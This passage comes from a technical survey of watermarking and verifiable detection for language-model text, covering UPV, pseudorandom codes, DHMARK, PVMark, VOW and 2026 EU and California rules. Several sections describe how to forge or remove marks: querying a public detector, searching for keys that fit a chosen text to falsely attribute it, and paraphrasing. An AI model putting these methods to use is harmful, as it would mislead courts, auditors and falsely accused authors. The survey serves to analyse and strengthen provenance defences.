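Nobody has proved UPV unforgeable. Liu, Pan and colleagues argue that working out the marking rule from the detector is much harder than training the detector from the marking rule. They tried two attacks, one that used the detector to train a copy of the marking network and one that counted word frequencies. Both mostly failed unless the marking network took very few tokens as input. But a forger can alter a single text until the detector accepts it, without knowing the rule. The image experiments show how easily this kind of search can fool a neural network.

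Liu, Pan and colleagues also assume that anyone trying to remove the mark does not have the detector, which is no longer true once the provider publishes it.

### Codes that look random

*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) presents a different approach that tolerates many more edits. A language model uses random numbers to choose its words, and this scheme replaces them with codewords that look random to anyone without a secret key. The key reveals a pattern in the codewords that survives many errors.

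Suppose the model writes in bits and gives the next one a 70% chance of being 1. If the codeword bit is 1, the model always writes 1. If the codeword bit is 0, the model writes 1 40% of the time. The average is still 70%, so the output looks normal, but it matches the codeword 80% of the time.

The secret key is a list of small groups of positions in which the codeword contains an even number of ones. In a text that agrees with the codeword 80% of the time, a group of three positions passes this test with probability 0.608, compared with 0.5 for unrelated text. Over 1,000 groups, about 608 pass, compared with 500 expected by chance, with a standard deviation of 16. If an editor replaces a tenth of the bits with random bits, about 579 groups still pass, which is five standard deviations above chance. Secure codes use larger groups, and they need more of them because larger groups are more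 sensitive to errors.

Christ and Gunn prove that their watermark can survive random replacements at any fixed rate below 50%, and random deletions at any fixed rate below 100%, if the text is long enough. It was the first undetectable watermark to tolerate a fixed rate of errors. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) constructs the first public-key code over bits that withstands insertions and deletions chosen by an attacker.

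In these codes, however, "public-key" means that anyone can embed the mark but only the holder of the secret key can detect it, as *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2025) explains. This could suit a regulator that wants many companies to use one mark and intends to do all the checking itself, but it does not let outsiders check a text. A positive result would not identify the author either, since anybody could have added the mark. Christ and Gunn also describe a version with public attribution, but according to Lin and colleagues, it relies on ordinary signatures and loses its robustness.

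### A signed registry in place of a signature in the text

In DHMARK, by Fu and colleagues, the provider publishes a signed registry record instead of embedding a signature in the text. The record contains a short random code, usually 32 bits. The text only has to provide enough evidence to match it to a record.

A public rule turns the code into 96 equations, each of which adds three of the code's bits modulo 2. If the three bits for equation 17 are 1, 0 and 1, the answer is 0. Every possible next token gets a label containing an equation number and a proposed answer, which depends on the four tokens before it. The model favours tokens whose proposed answers are correct, such as one labelled "equation 17, answer 0". A reader collects the labels from the text, takes the majority answer for each equation, and looks for a signed record that matches enough of these answers.

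Since the votes are spread over the whole text, an edit destroys only the votes near it. Fu and colleagues tested 30 texts of 2,000 tokens. The detector recognised all 30 when they were unaltered, and 29 after the researchers deleted or replaced a tenth of the tokens at random. With 500-token texts, it recognised 24 of 30 after the same deletions. The researchers did not test paraphrasing or measure the quality of the text.

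The detector also rejected all 90 negative examples, which is inconsistent with the rule in the paper. An unmarked text should agree with about half of any record's answers by chance, so the default rule, which accepts agreement of 50% or more, should have accepted roughly half of the unmarked texts. Fu and colleagues also report no false alarms at a threshold of 30%, which nearly every unmarked text should pass. The prototype must therefore calculate the score differently from the printed formula, so the experiment provides little evidence about the error rate of the published rule.

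A larger registry also needs a stricter threshold, because each record gives an unmarked text another chance to match. With 96 equations and a threshold of 70%, the paper's bound on a chance match is about one in 2,000 per record, which is too high for a registry with a million records. At 90%, the bound is below one in ten million for the whole registry, but more edited texts would fail to match. The reader must also know the record's context, including the prompt and the model's settings, which a journalist who finds a text online may not have.

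The most serious gap is that the prototype lets anyone calculate the labels, which should depend on a secret key but be checkable by any reader with a public one. Fu and colleagues outline how to do this with Diffie-Hellman cryptography, a standard way to derive shared secrets from public keys, but the prototype uses a placeholder instead. A forger can therefore pick a published record and choose tokens that count as votes for it.

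Even a working version of the public check may not prevent this. There are only 192 possible labels (96 equations with two answers each), so a forger could test them all for each candidate token, as the detector does. The provider could instead issue a separate proof for each token's label, but those proofs would have to accompany the text or be stored in the registry. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their security theorem does not cover an attacker who uses the public detector to construct a matching text.

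## PVMark: proving the result of a secret text detector

If a provider publishes its detector, forgers can use it to test their attempts. The provider can instead keep the detector secret and prove each result, as the owners of image watermarks can. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) provides such proofs for three existing text watermarks, including Google's SynthID-Text.

### Counting green tokens

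The simplest of the three is the green-list watermark from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). A random number generator, seeded with the secret key and the previous token, shuffles the vocabulary. The first part of the shuffled list, for example a quarter, becomes green, and the rest becomes red. The software then adds a constant $\delta$ to the score of every green token. With $\delta = 2$, each green token becomes $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely relative to the red ones. A model that would have picked a green token 25% of the time now does so 71% of the time. Where only one continuation makes sense, as with "Obama" after "Barack", the bonus has almost no effect.

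The detector needs the key but not the model. For a text of $T$ tokens, of which $G$ are green, and a green list that covers a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, the score is

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

In an example from the paper, a text of 36 tokens contains 28 green ones. Chance would give 9 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.6, so $z$ is about 7.3. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use the normal curve to put the probability of such a count in ordinary text at $6 \times 10^{-14}$. The normal curve is inaccurate this far from the average of such a short text, and an exact binomial calculation gives about $5 \times 10^{-11}$. Both probabilities are tiny, but the exact one is several hundred times larger, so a court should ask for it.

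Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging texts with $z$ above 4, which should wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unwatermarked texts. This rate assumes that token pairs are independent, but a person who writes "Barack Obama" thirty times may repeat the same green pair thirty times. They therefore recommend counting each distinct pair once. *VOW* tested the scheme on a million unwatermarked texts at a nominal rate of 1 in 100,000 and found 10 false positives, the expected number. A variant that uses the four previous tokens produced 136 false positives.

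### A proof of the count

PVMark adds a commitment and a proof to this detector:

1. The owner publishes a commitment to the key, in practice a hash of it.
2. The owner's model generates text with that key.
3. When somebody asks about a text, the owner runs the detector and publishes the green count with a zero-knowledge proof that the count is correct.
4. The verifier checks the proof and calculates $z$ from the count.

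The verifier sees the text, the settings and the count of green tokens, but not which tokens are green. However, if the owner proves the counts for two texts that differ in a single pair of tokens, the difference between the counts reveals the colour of that pair. An owner who answers many requests could therefore gradually leak the lists, much like the image detectors that revealed exact scores. Proving only that the count exceeds a threshold would leak less, and the verifier doesn't need to know more than that.

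The algorithm that Duan and colleagues print for the green list and SynthID-Text never checks the key against the commitment, which is missing from its public inputs. A proof built as printed would show only that *some* key gives the stated count. Duan and colleagues clearly intend the check, because they rely on the commitment to stop an owner from denying a harmful text by running the detector with a wrong key. Adding the check would take one more hash in a circuit that already contains hundreds.

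The algorithm also counts every position, including repeated pairs. The verifier cannot correct for this afterwards without knowing which pairs are green. But the text is public, so the two sides could first agree on the list of distinct pairs, and the prover could then prove the count for that list.

### Rewriting the detector as a circuit

The circuits behind succinct proofs add and multiply numbers modulo a large prime. Shuffling a vocabulary is expensive in this format, because a token's colour depends on where some 50,000 other tokens end up. PVMark therefore gives each token its own number,

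$$g = \mathrm{Hash}(\text{key}, \text{previous token}, \text{token}),$$

and calls the token green if $g$ is less than $\gamma$ times the prime. If the numbers ran from 0 to 99 and a quarter of the vocabulary were green, the threshold would be 25. "Cat" after "the" would be green with a value of 17, and "dog" would be red with a value of 63. The circuit checks one hash and one comparison for each token in the text and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. The green list no longer covers exactly a quarter, but with 50,265 tokens its size typically varies by only about 100 around an average of 12,566.

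The choice of hash function also affects how much computation the proof takes. SHA-256 scrambles individual bits, and each of those steps has to be proved separately in a circuit. MiMC, Poseidon and Poseidon2 consist mostly of additions and multiplications, so they take much less computation to prove.

Duan and colleagues also found that SHA-256's outputs are unevenly spread over the circuit's numbers. The outputs range up to $2^{256}$, about 5.3 times the prime. If the larger values wrap round, each of the lowest 29% of the circuit's numbers comes up six times for every five times that each of the others does, which matches the size of the imbalance in their test. A threshold meant to make a quarter of tokens green would then make 28% green. An unmarked text of 2,000 tokens would have an average $z$ of about 3.5 and would exceed 4 about three times in ten. The other three functions passed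 the test.

Duan and colleagues reduce the computation needed for the comparison by checking binary digits in groups of eight, instead of one at a time, against a table of the values from 0 to 255.

SynthID-Text needs more hashing. It gives each candidate token 30 random bits and runs a knockout tournament, in which the token with the higher bit wins each match. The detector averages the bits of the tokens in the text, and an unmarked text should average about one half. PVMark calculates each bit by checking whether a hash is in the lower half of its range.

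The third scheme, Segment-Watermark, hides a 24-bit message in six pieces. For each piece, the detector tries all 16 possible values and keeps the one with the most green tokens. A secret table determines which tokens carry which piece, so the owner publishes a commitment to this table as well. That commitment also includes the key, so this version ties the proof to a fixed key even as printed.

The model must generate text with the same hash and threshold that the proof uses. An owner therefore has to adopt PVMark's version of a watermark in advance, and cannot use these circuits for text that an ordinary SynthID-Text system has already marked.

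### Folding many checks into one

A text of 2,000 tokens requires the same small check about 2,000 times. PVMark's fastest version for long texts uses *folding*, a technique from *Nova* (Kothapalli, Setty and Tzialla) that merges two checks into one of the same size.

Take the checks $2 \times 3 = 6$ and $4 \times 5 = 20$. Simply adding them does not work, since $(2+4) \times (3+5)$ is 48 and $6 + 20$ is 26. Nova allows a scale factor $u$ and an error term $e$, so that a check has the form $a \times b = u \times c + e$. An ordinary check has $u = 1$ and $e = 0$. To fold the two:

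1. The prover calculates a correction from the cross products, $2 \times 5 + 4 \times 3 - 6 - 20 = -4$, and commits to it.
2. A random number $r$ arrives, say 3. In practice it comes from a hash.
3. The prover adds $r$ times the second check to the first, which gives $a = 14$, $b = 18$, $c = 66$ and $u = 4$. The error term is $r$ times the correction, or −12.

The merged check holds, because $14 \times 18 = 252$ and $4 \times 66 - 12 = 252$. If the prover had claimed that $4 \times 5 = 21$, the right-hand side would be 261. A correction of −8 would hide the mistake, but only for $r = 3$, and the prover has to commit to the correction before learning $r$.

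The prover then folds in the remaining checks one by one. At the end, the prover proves the last merged check and that every fold followed the rules. Each fold adds about 20,000 constraints regardless of step size, so very small steps are wasteful. With Poseidon and texts of 2,000 tokens, Duan and colleagues got the best results using steps of 100 tokens for the green list and 25 for SynthID-Text. Nova needs no trusted setup.

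In its usual form, Nova would make the running count public after each step, so attackers could see how many green tokens each stretch of text contains. PVMark instead passes along a hash of the running count combined with a secret number, and reveals only the final total.

The guarantee also depends on the software. *SoK* (2024), a survey of vulnerabilities in succinct proof systems, describes a soundness flaw in Nova's original implementation. Such a flaw can let a prover produce a valid-looking proof of a false count. Researchers later published a fix for the Nova flaw and a security proof.

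### Running time and proof size

Duan and colleagues implemented 29 variants, using the three watermarks, the three suitable hash functions and four proof systems: Groth16, PlonK, halo2 and Nova. They did not build every combination; Segment-Watermark, for example, ran only with Nova. The test server's 256 GB of memory was too little to measure PlonK fully on SynthID-Text. Of the three hash functions, Poseidon needed the least computation.

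| Watermark | Text length | Setup and proving with Nova |
|---|---|---|
| Green list | 200 tokens | about 16 s |
| Green list | 2,000 tokens | about 30 s |
| SynthID-Text | 200 tokens | about 32 s |
| SynthID-Text | 2,000 tokens | about 175 s |
| Segment-Watermark | 1,920 tokens | about 75 s, with the six pieces in parallel |

No variant took more than two seconds to verify. For a green-list text of 200 tokens, the proof is 0.8 KB with Groth16, 2.3 KB with PlonK, about 10 KB with Nova and 14 KB with halo2. All four fit easily in an email, so Groth16's smaller proofs hardly justify the trusted setup it needs for each circuit.

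Duan and colleagues report that detection, text quality and resistance to editing are almost the same with PVMark as without it. The main text supports this mainly with the tests of the hash functions, and the results for the watermarks are in a supplement. *VOW* offers some independent evidence, because it also replaces the shuffled list with a threshold. At a nominal false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it produced 6 false positives in a million texts and detected 99.4% of marked texts of 200 tokens.

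Proving times may fall further. Nethermind's *Proving AI Authorship Without Revealing the Watermark* (2026) describes zkWM, another system for proving green-list counts. The company reports that proving and verifying together take 305 to 455 milliseconds on a desktop processor for texts of 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. It does not say in its announcement whether the lists change with the previous token. If they stay fixed, much of the speed could come from avoiding a hash for every token, but attackers could also work out the lists more easily by counting words.

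### Finding a key to fit the text

A correct count is good evidence only if the owner fixed the key without knowing the text. Otherwise, someone who wants to falsely claim credit for an article, or falsely show that a student's essay came from a model, could try random keys on the text until one gives a high score, commit to that key, and issue a valid proof.

At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, finding a key that works takes about 100,000 tries on average. For a 200-token text, that is 20 million hashes, or about seven minutes at 50,000 hashes a second. Getting a score as high as 28 green tokens out of 36 would take some 20 billion tries, or about six months on one processor core and two days on a hundred cores at the same speed per core. The claimant has to make the slow zero-knowledge proof only once, for the key that works.

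A stricter threshold would help with long texts. In one set of tests by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, with half the vocabulary green, marked texts of 200 tokens had about 160 green tokens on average. An unmarked text has less than a one in $10^{16}$ chance of scoring that high, so almost no one could find one by searching. But a verifier who required such scores would reject most short or edited texts.

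The better remedy is a commitment made before the text was written. This timing is harder to check for a text than for a model, because many texts, unlike models, have no release date. A leaked memo, for example, may have surfaced long after the claimant first saw it.

As with marks in models, an early date proves little if the owner committed to many keys. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend correcting the threshold when a detector tries several keys. With ten keys, each would need a false-positive rate of 1 in a million to keep the total at 1 in 100,000. *VOW* similarly warns about trying several registered setups and reporting only the one that passes.

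An owner can search for a false match among texts as well as among keys. If the detector wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 unmarked texts, a company with one properly dated key that scans ten million unmarked web pages should find about 100 that pass, and it can issue a valid proof for each. A verifier therefore needs to know how the claimant found the text.

### Texts the owner will not test

PVMark makes the text a public input, so everyone who checks the proof has to see it. This is fine for a published article, but a hospital or law firm could not use PVMark for confidential documents. *VOW* lets the holder of a text have it checked without showing it to the detector's operator.

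The owner may also decline to issue a proof. Duan and colleagues describe a case where an authorised party traces a harmful text and the owner cannot deny the result, but this works only if that party already has the key. Key holders restrict access even to ordinary detectors. For example, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic offers its detection service to selected enterprises that need to check their own Claude outputs, and invites others to register interest.

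Someone without the key has little chance of establishing alone whether a model's text is watermarked. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to detect the SynthID-Text watermark that Anthropic says its newer Claude models carry. A published test for green-list watermarks, which also detects SynthID-Text on models that testers mark themselves, found nothing in ten initial configurations. A redesigned test found a shift in Claude Fable's word choices, but the model had refused 44% of the requests and the refusals were unevenly spread, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance.

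This matters for negative results too. An owner could commit to a key that its model never uses and then truthfully prove, for any text, that the count is no higher than chance. An auditor could catch this by generating new text with the owner's service and demanding proofs for it.

### From a marked text to a stolen model

Duan and colleagues also propose using PVMark to prove theft. They say that if a suspect's text carries the mark and the proof is valid, this confirms that the suspect illegally possesses the model. This does not follow, because many people obtain marked text lawfully. A customer can post an answer from the owner's service on a website, and the suspect can copy it from there. Even a document that a person drafted can carry the mark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that press officers who use Claude to tidy up or translate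 their own press release may stamp it with an AI signature.

A thief can also avoid PVMark's watermarks by copying the model's weights and running them with ordinary sampling software. Desyatirikov distinguishes watermarks in a model's weights from those that software adds while choosing tokens, and all three of PVMark's watermarks are the second kind. The thief's text is therefore unmarked, and the owner has nothing to detect. A trigger-set watermark would still be in the stolen weights.

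A judge could get stronger evidence by asking the suspect's service questions the owner has not seen. If thousands of tokens of fresh answers carry the mark, the suspect cannot have copied them from a customer's website. The service may still be forwarding the questions to the owner's model through a paid account, which the owner could check for in its logs. Or the suspect may have trained a separate model on marked answers, since a model can learn a watermark from the text it is trained on. That might breach the owner's terms of use, but it is different from stealing the weights.

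## VOW: checking a text without showing it to the detector's operator

A law firm receives a confidential report from an outside expert and wants to know whether a language model wrote it. PVMark is unsuitable because the report is confidential, and an ordinary online detector would let the model's provider keep a copy and give a false answer. If the report contains a costly mistake, the provider has a reason to deny that its model wrote it.

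*VOW* describes a protocol in which an organisation, the auditor, examines a document it already holds. The provider keeps the key and runs only the part of the detector that needs the key, on disguised inputs. The auditor does the counting and the statistical test on its own computer.

### Computing a colour together

VOW marks text by favouring green tokens. Whether a token is green depends on the secret key, the token itself and the two tokens before it. Here, a "pair" means a token and its two-token context. The provider has the key and the auditor has the pairs, and each wants to keep its part secret.

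A *pseudorandom function* turns an input and a key into a number that looks random to anyone without the key. In an *oblivious* pseudorandom function, two parties compute that number together. The party with the input learns the number but not the key, and the party with the key learns neither the input nor the number. The function is *verifiable* if the key holder also proves that it used the key it had committed to.

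*Privacy Pass* (Davidson, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018) used such a function in a browser extension that worked with the network company Cloudflare. People who solved one of Cloudflare's tests for humans received passes that let them skip later tests, and Cloudflare could not link a pass to the person who earned it. VOW follows the later, detailed specification in *RFC 9497* (Davidson, Faz-Hernandez and colleagues).

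The function is

$$F(s, x) = H_2\big(x,\; H_1(x)^s\big),$$

where $s$ is the provider's key and $x$ is a pair. The first hash, $H_1$, turns the pair into an element of a group, and the second, $H_2$, turns the result into an ordinary number. If this number is below a public threshold, the token is green.

The group from the Schnorr example, the powers of 2 modulo 23 with exponents taken modulo 11, is small enough to calculate in by hand. Suppose the provider has the same secret key, 7, and public key, 13, and the auditor's pair hashes to 3.

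1. The auditor picks a random exponent, 4, and sends the provider $3^4 = 12$.
2. The provider raises this to its key and returns $12^7 = 16$.
3. The auditor removes the blinding. Since $4 \times 3 = 12$, which is 1 modulo 11, raising a number to the power 3 undoes raising it to the power 4. The result is $16^3 = 2$.

The provider would have calculated the same number from the unblinded pair, because $3^7$ is also 2. The auditor puts this number and the pair into $H_2$ to get the colour.

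The provider has seen only the number 12, which could have come from any pair. If the pair had hashed to 9, for example, the exponent 2 would also have given 12. Every possible hash except 1 has exactly one exponent that leads to 12, and the auditor chose the exponent at random, so the provider could not identify the pair even with unlimited computing power. The key has weaker protection, since its secrecy depends on the group being too large to search, with around $2^{252}$ elements or more.

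### Proving that the key was the published one

The provider still has to show that it raised 12 to the power 7 and not to some other power. Davidson, Goldberg and colleagues use a proof by Chaum and Pedersen, which amounts to running Schnorr's protocol on two numbers at once. The provider picks a random number, 5, and calculates $2^5 = 9$ and $12^5 = 18$. A hash of all the values supplies the challenge, say 3. The provider answers with $5 + 3 \times 7 = 26$, which is 4 modulo 11. The auditor then checks two equations modulo 23:

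$$2^4 = 9 \cdot 13^3 \quad\text{and}\quad 12^4 = 18 \cdot 16^3.$$

Both hold, the first with the value 16 and the second with 13. As in Schnorr's protocol, a provider that had used a different exponent could have passed only one challenge in eleven.

A text has hundreds of pairs, and a separate proof for each would be wasteful, so the specification combines them into one. It raises each blinded value and its answer to the same weight, which comes from a hash, then multiplies the blinded values together and the answers together. The provider proves only that the second product is the first one raised to the key. Suppose the auditor also sent a second blinded value, 6, to which the right answer is $6^7 = 3$. With weights 2 and 3, the blinded values combine to $12^2 \cdot 6^3 = 8$ and the answers to $16^2 \cdot 3^3 = 12$, and a single proof shows that 12 is $8^7$. Without weights, a dishonest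 provider could swap the two answers without changing their product. With these weights, the swapped answers would combine to 18, and the proof would fail.

The combined proof is 64 bytes however long the text is. If it fails, the auditor discards the whole batch without learning which answer was wrong.

In the RFC, Davidson and colleagues note that the security analysis they build on covers a single key without batching. VOW's protection against false answers assumes that the combined proof is sound, which that analysis does not fully cover. The secrecy of the text does not depend on this assumption.

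They also warn that every answer makes the key slightly easier for an attacker to work out. The best known attacks reduce the security level, in bits, by half the base-2 logarithm of the number of answers, so a trillion answers, or about $2^{40}$, would bring a 128-bit group down to 108 bits. Breaking the key would still be far from feasible, and a provider can limit requests or change its key from time to time.

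### From setup record to verdict

The complete protocol runs as follows:

1. Before using the watermark, the provider publishes a signed *setup record*. It contains the public key and the exact detection rule, including how to derive the pairs from a text and how strict the test is.
2. The provider's model generates text with a preference for green tokens. The provider knows the key, so it can calculate the colours directly.
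3. The auditor lists the distinct pairs in its document, hashes each one, and blinds each with a fresh random exponent.
4. The provider raises all the blinded values to its key and returns the answers with one proof.
5. The auditor checks the proof against the public key in the setup record.
6. The auditor removes the blinding, counts the green pairs, and applies the test.
7. The auditor keeps the exchange, the blinding exponents and the result as a transcript.

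Like PVMark, VOW gives each token its own number instead of shuffling the vocabulary. If it used a list drawn from a shuffled vocabulary, the two sides would have to check secretly whether a token is on the list, which takes more work as the vocabulary grows.

With separate numbers, detection needs little computation, but generation could be very slow because the provider would have to calculate colours for about 152,000 candidates at every step. VOW avoids most of that work. The model draws a token in the ordinary way and keeps it if it is green. If it is red, the model keeps it with probability $e^{-3}$, about 5%, and otherwise draws again. This gives every token the same probability as adding a bonus of 3 to the score of every green token would, and it takes about 1.9 draws per token on average. In the tests, a token took 31 milliseconds, compared with 25 without a watermark and 429 when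 the software coloured the whole vocabulary. The gap was wider on a busy server with 32 texts in progress at once, where a token took 80 milliseconds with the watermark and 33 without.

### How many green pairs are enough

Suppose the document contains 200 distinct pairs and the setup record makes half of all pairs green. In an unmarked text, the colours behave like 200 coin flips. The p-value of a count $g$ is the probability of getting at least that many heads:

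$$p = \frac{1}{2^{200}} \sum_{j=g}^{200} \binom{200}{j}.$$

For $g = 130$ the sum gives about 1.3 in 100,000, slightly above the limit of 1 in 100,000. For $g = 131$ it gives about 0.69 in 100,000, so the text passes if at least 131 pairs (65.5%) are green. A marked text should reach this easily. With a bonus of 3, the model picks a green token 95% of the time at positions where it would otherwise pick one half the time. At many positions the model has less choice, but the average share of green pairs only has to reach about two thirds.

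Shorter texts need a higher share of green pairs to pass. A text with 30 pairs needs at least 27 green ones, and a text with fewer than 17 pairs cannot pass even if all of them are green.

Counting each pair only once helps prevent false alarms. In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) ran green-list detectors with ten different keys on 100,000 Wikipedia passages and found many more false alarms than the usual formula predicts. One unmarked entry about a genus of insects had a p-value of $10^{-21}$ because its formatting repeated a few tokens that happened to be green. When the researchers used the exact binomial test and counted each combination once, the false alarms matched the prediction for every detector whose colours depended on the preceding tokens.

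Even then, the coin flips are not perfectly independent from one text to the next. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) notes that natural language favours some word sequences, which can push p-values up or down in unmarked text. If a key colours many common phrases green, unmarked texts that use those phrases will tend to score higher. A provider can check for this by testing a new key on a large collection of unmarked texts before publishing the setup record.

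### What each side can be sure of

*VOW* proves three properties. The first, *input privacy*, means that the provider cannot distinguish between two texts with the same number of distinct pairs. The provider does learn that number, as well as which account sent the request and when. If a law firm audits a report the day before a trial, the provider can see that the firm checked a text that day, but not the report itself.

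*Detection soundness* means that an honest auditor who completes the protocol gets the correct result, except with negligible probability. The provider can refuse to answer, but it cannot turn a positive result into a negative one. It can refuse particular customers, but it would have difficulty refusing particular documents because it cannot see them.

*Transferable evidence* is evidence that the auditor can later use to convince somebody who took no part in the exchange. Unlike a live zero-knowledge proof, VOW's proof takes its challenge from a hash, so the auditor could not have made it up. The proof alone is not enough, because it covers only blinded values that could belong to any text. The blinding exponents in the transcript connect those values to the text that was checked.

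Suppose the expert disputes the law firm's finding, and a court appoints a reviewer. The law firm gives the reviewer the report and the transcript, and the reviewer makes four checks:

1. The provider signed the setup record, and it is the one that the transcript names.
2. The pairs in the report match the entries in the transcript one to one, and each pair's hash, raised to the recorded exponent, gives the recorded blinded value.
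3. The proof is valid for all the blinded values and answers, under the public key in the setup record.
4. Removing the blinding gives the recorded count and the recorded verdict.

The reviewer needs neither the secret key nor the provider's help, so the check works even if the provider has gone out of business. The law firm has to show the report to the reviewer but not to the provider.

A dishonest auditor could lie about the exponents. In the small group, the auditor could claim that 12 came from a pair with hash 9 and exponent 2, since $9^2$ is also 12. The reviewer would then remove the blinding from the answer, 16, by raising it to the power 6, which undoes the exponent 2. The result is 4, which is $9^7$, the correct value for the pair with hash 9. Any exponent that passes the second check therefore gives a true colour. The auditor can't leave out red pairs either, because the reviewer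 derives the complete list from the text.

The auditor chooses what to present to the reviewer as the text, so an auditor who wants to hide the use of a model could test only a short excerpt, where a pass requires 90% green pairs instead of 66%. *VOW* therefore recommends that an organisation's audit policy specify the document's boundaries and which setup record to use before anyone runs the test.

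### Results from 2026

The researchers tested VOW mainly on news articles continued by Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. At a nominal false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, VOW detected 93.6% of marked texts of 100 tokens and 99.4% of those of 200 tokens. It wrongly flagged six of a million unmarked texts, fewer than the ten allowed at that rate, but with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 2 to 14 in a million. At a looser limit of 1 in 100, it flagged 8,113 unmarked texts, compared with the 10,000 allowed. Some shortfall is normal because counts are whole numbers, which usually makes the test slightly stricter than its limit.

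A smaller bonus for green tokens makes the mark slightly harder to detect and does less damage to the text:

| | No watermark | Bonus of 2.5 | Bonus of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked texts of 200 tokens detected | – | 98.7% | 99.4% |
| Perplexity (lower is more fluent) | 5.10 | 6.23 | 6.71 |
| School mathematics problems solved | 81.1% | 78.5% | 78.0% |
| Programming problems solved | 54.9% | 53.7% | 50.0% |

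Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is according to another language model. The programming test has only 164 problems, so the first two results differ by two problems. For comparison, a standard green-list watermark reduced the scores to 75.6% in mathematics and 45.7% in programming.

Detection took 62 milliseconds for a 500-token text, excluding network time. PVMark needs about 16 seconds to set up and prove a green count for a shorter text. The two figures come from different machines, but most of the difference arises because PVMark has to prove every hash inside a circuit. VOW's provider proves only that it used the same exponent throughout, and the auditor calculates the hashes itself.

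The protocol sends about 13.5 times as much data as the text contains, because each pair requires a group element of roughly 32 bytes in each direction and the average token is less than five characters long. A page of 3,000 characters requires about 40 KB, less than a small photograph.

Editing does more harm because changing one token alters up to three pairs, its own and those of the next two tokens, whose contexts include it. Suppose 160 of a text's 200 pairs are green. If an editor replaces a tenth of the tokens at random, about 73% of the pairs survive, and the expected green count drops to about 144, which still passes. If the editor replaces 30%, only about a third survive, and the expected count of 121 is too low to pass. With a one-token context, editing would alter fewer pairs, but an attacker could more easily build a table of colours that works for many texts.

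The researchers replaced 30% of the eligible words, such as nouns and verbs, with synonyms. Given enough text, the detector still caught more than 85% of the marked samples at the looser limit of 1 in 100. After GPT-3.5 Turbo or the newer GPT-5.6 Luna paraphrased the texts, the detector found fewer than 10% of them at the same limit, and none of the other schemes in the comparison remained reliable. If somebody may have run a report through a second model, a negative result is therefore weak evidence that the watermarked model didn't write the original.

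### When the verdict is correct but misleading

A text can test positive even if the provider's model never wrote it. Anyone with access to the detection service can learn the colours of the words they are considering and favour the green ones until the text has enough green pairs to pass. The transcript would be valid and all four of the reviewer's checks would succeed. Someone who wanted to embarrass the expert could plant a report written this way.

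The blinding makes this abuse harder to stop. The owner of an image watermark can notice when somebody keeps submitting slightly different versions of one picture, but VOW's provider cannot compare texts it never sees. It can still count requests. An honest audit sends all its pairs in one batch, whereas somebody choosing words one after another needs answers along the way and so has to send separate requests. A provider could therefore limit the number of requests per customer, or serve only organisations it has vetted. But strict limits would weaken the argument that outsiders no longer depend on the provider's goodwill.

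The provider has other ways to mislead an auditor without giving a false answer. As with PVMark, it could publish one key and mark texts with another, or leave the mark out of some customers' texts. Auditors would have to test fresh outputs to notice. The provider could also use its key outside the declared service to mark text from another source.

Legitimate key changes cause a milder problem. If a provider replaces its key every month, an auditor who doesn't know when in the past year a document was written may have to test it against twelve setup records. Correcting for twelve tests raises the threshold for 200 pairs from 131 to 135, which most marked texts of that length should still reach.

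## Meta's split-key detector: one key public, one key private

VOW's auditor still needs the provider to answer every request, a dependence that public detection would end. Lawmakers in Europe and California now want people to be able to check whether content is AI-generated, although the rules require less for text than for pictures.

### Legal duties in 2026

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a format that software can read. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the duty applies from 2 August 2026 to systems that reach the market on or after that date, with a deadline of 2 December 2026 for older systems. Milis and colleagues add that the marking methods must be interoperable as far as technically feasible.

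A code of practice published in June 2026 contains a more specific commitment to offer a detector. The code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), but providers that sign it must offer a detection tool, in principle for free. The law firm Freshfields reports that the tool must either run on EU servers or be something users can run themselves, and that the code aims to save people from having to try each provider's detector in turn. But another law firm, PLMJ, says the code treats access to less reliable methods separately, and gives watermark detection in free-form text as an example of such a method.

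California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) became operative on 2 August 2026, after an amendment delayed it from January. It applies to generative AI systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly visitors or users. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), providers' main duties are to put hidden provenance information into images, video and audio, give users the option of a visible label, and offer a free public detection tool. The amending bill, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), describes a tool for image, video and audio content and does not mention text.

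### What outsiders can check today

Providers make the same distinction between text and other media. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a tool to which anyone can upload a picture or sound file. The tool checks for SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google, and for Content Credentials, which are signed metadata. It recognises only content from OpenAI's own products.

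Anthropic has a free public checker for the Content Credentials in files that Claude creates. Its detector for watermarked text is in private preview, open to selected enterprises and to organisations such as regulators, police forces, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and schools.

OpenAI announced its text watermark in October 2026 and restricts the detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, the company said it did this because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

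Researchers usually justify secrecy by saying that a public detector would help attackers, but Milis and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, point out that nobody had systematically measured how much it would help.

### Four levels of access

They compare four situations. In the first, attackers have no detector and alter the text blindly. In the second, a public service returns only whether it classifies a text as marked. In the third, it returns the text's p-value, and in the fourth, a score for every token.

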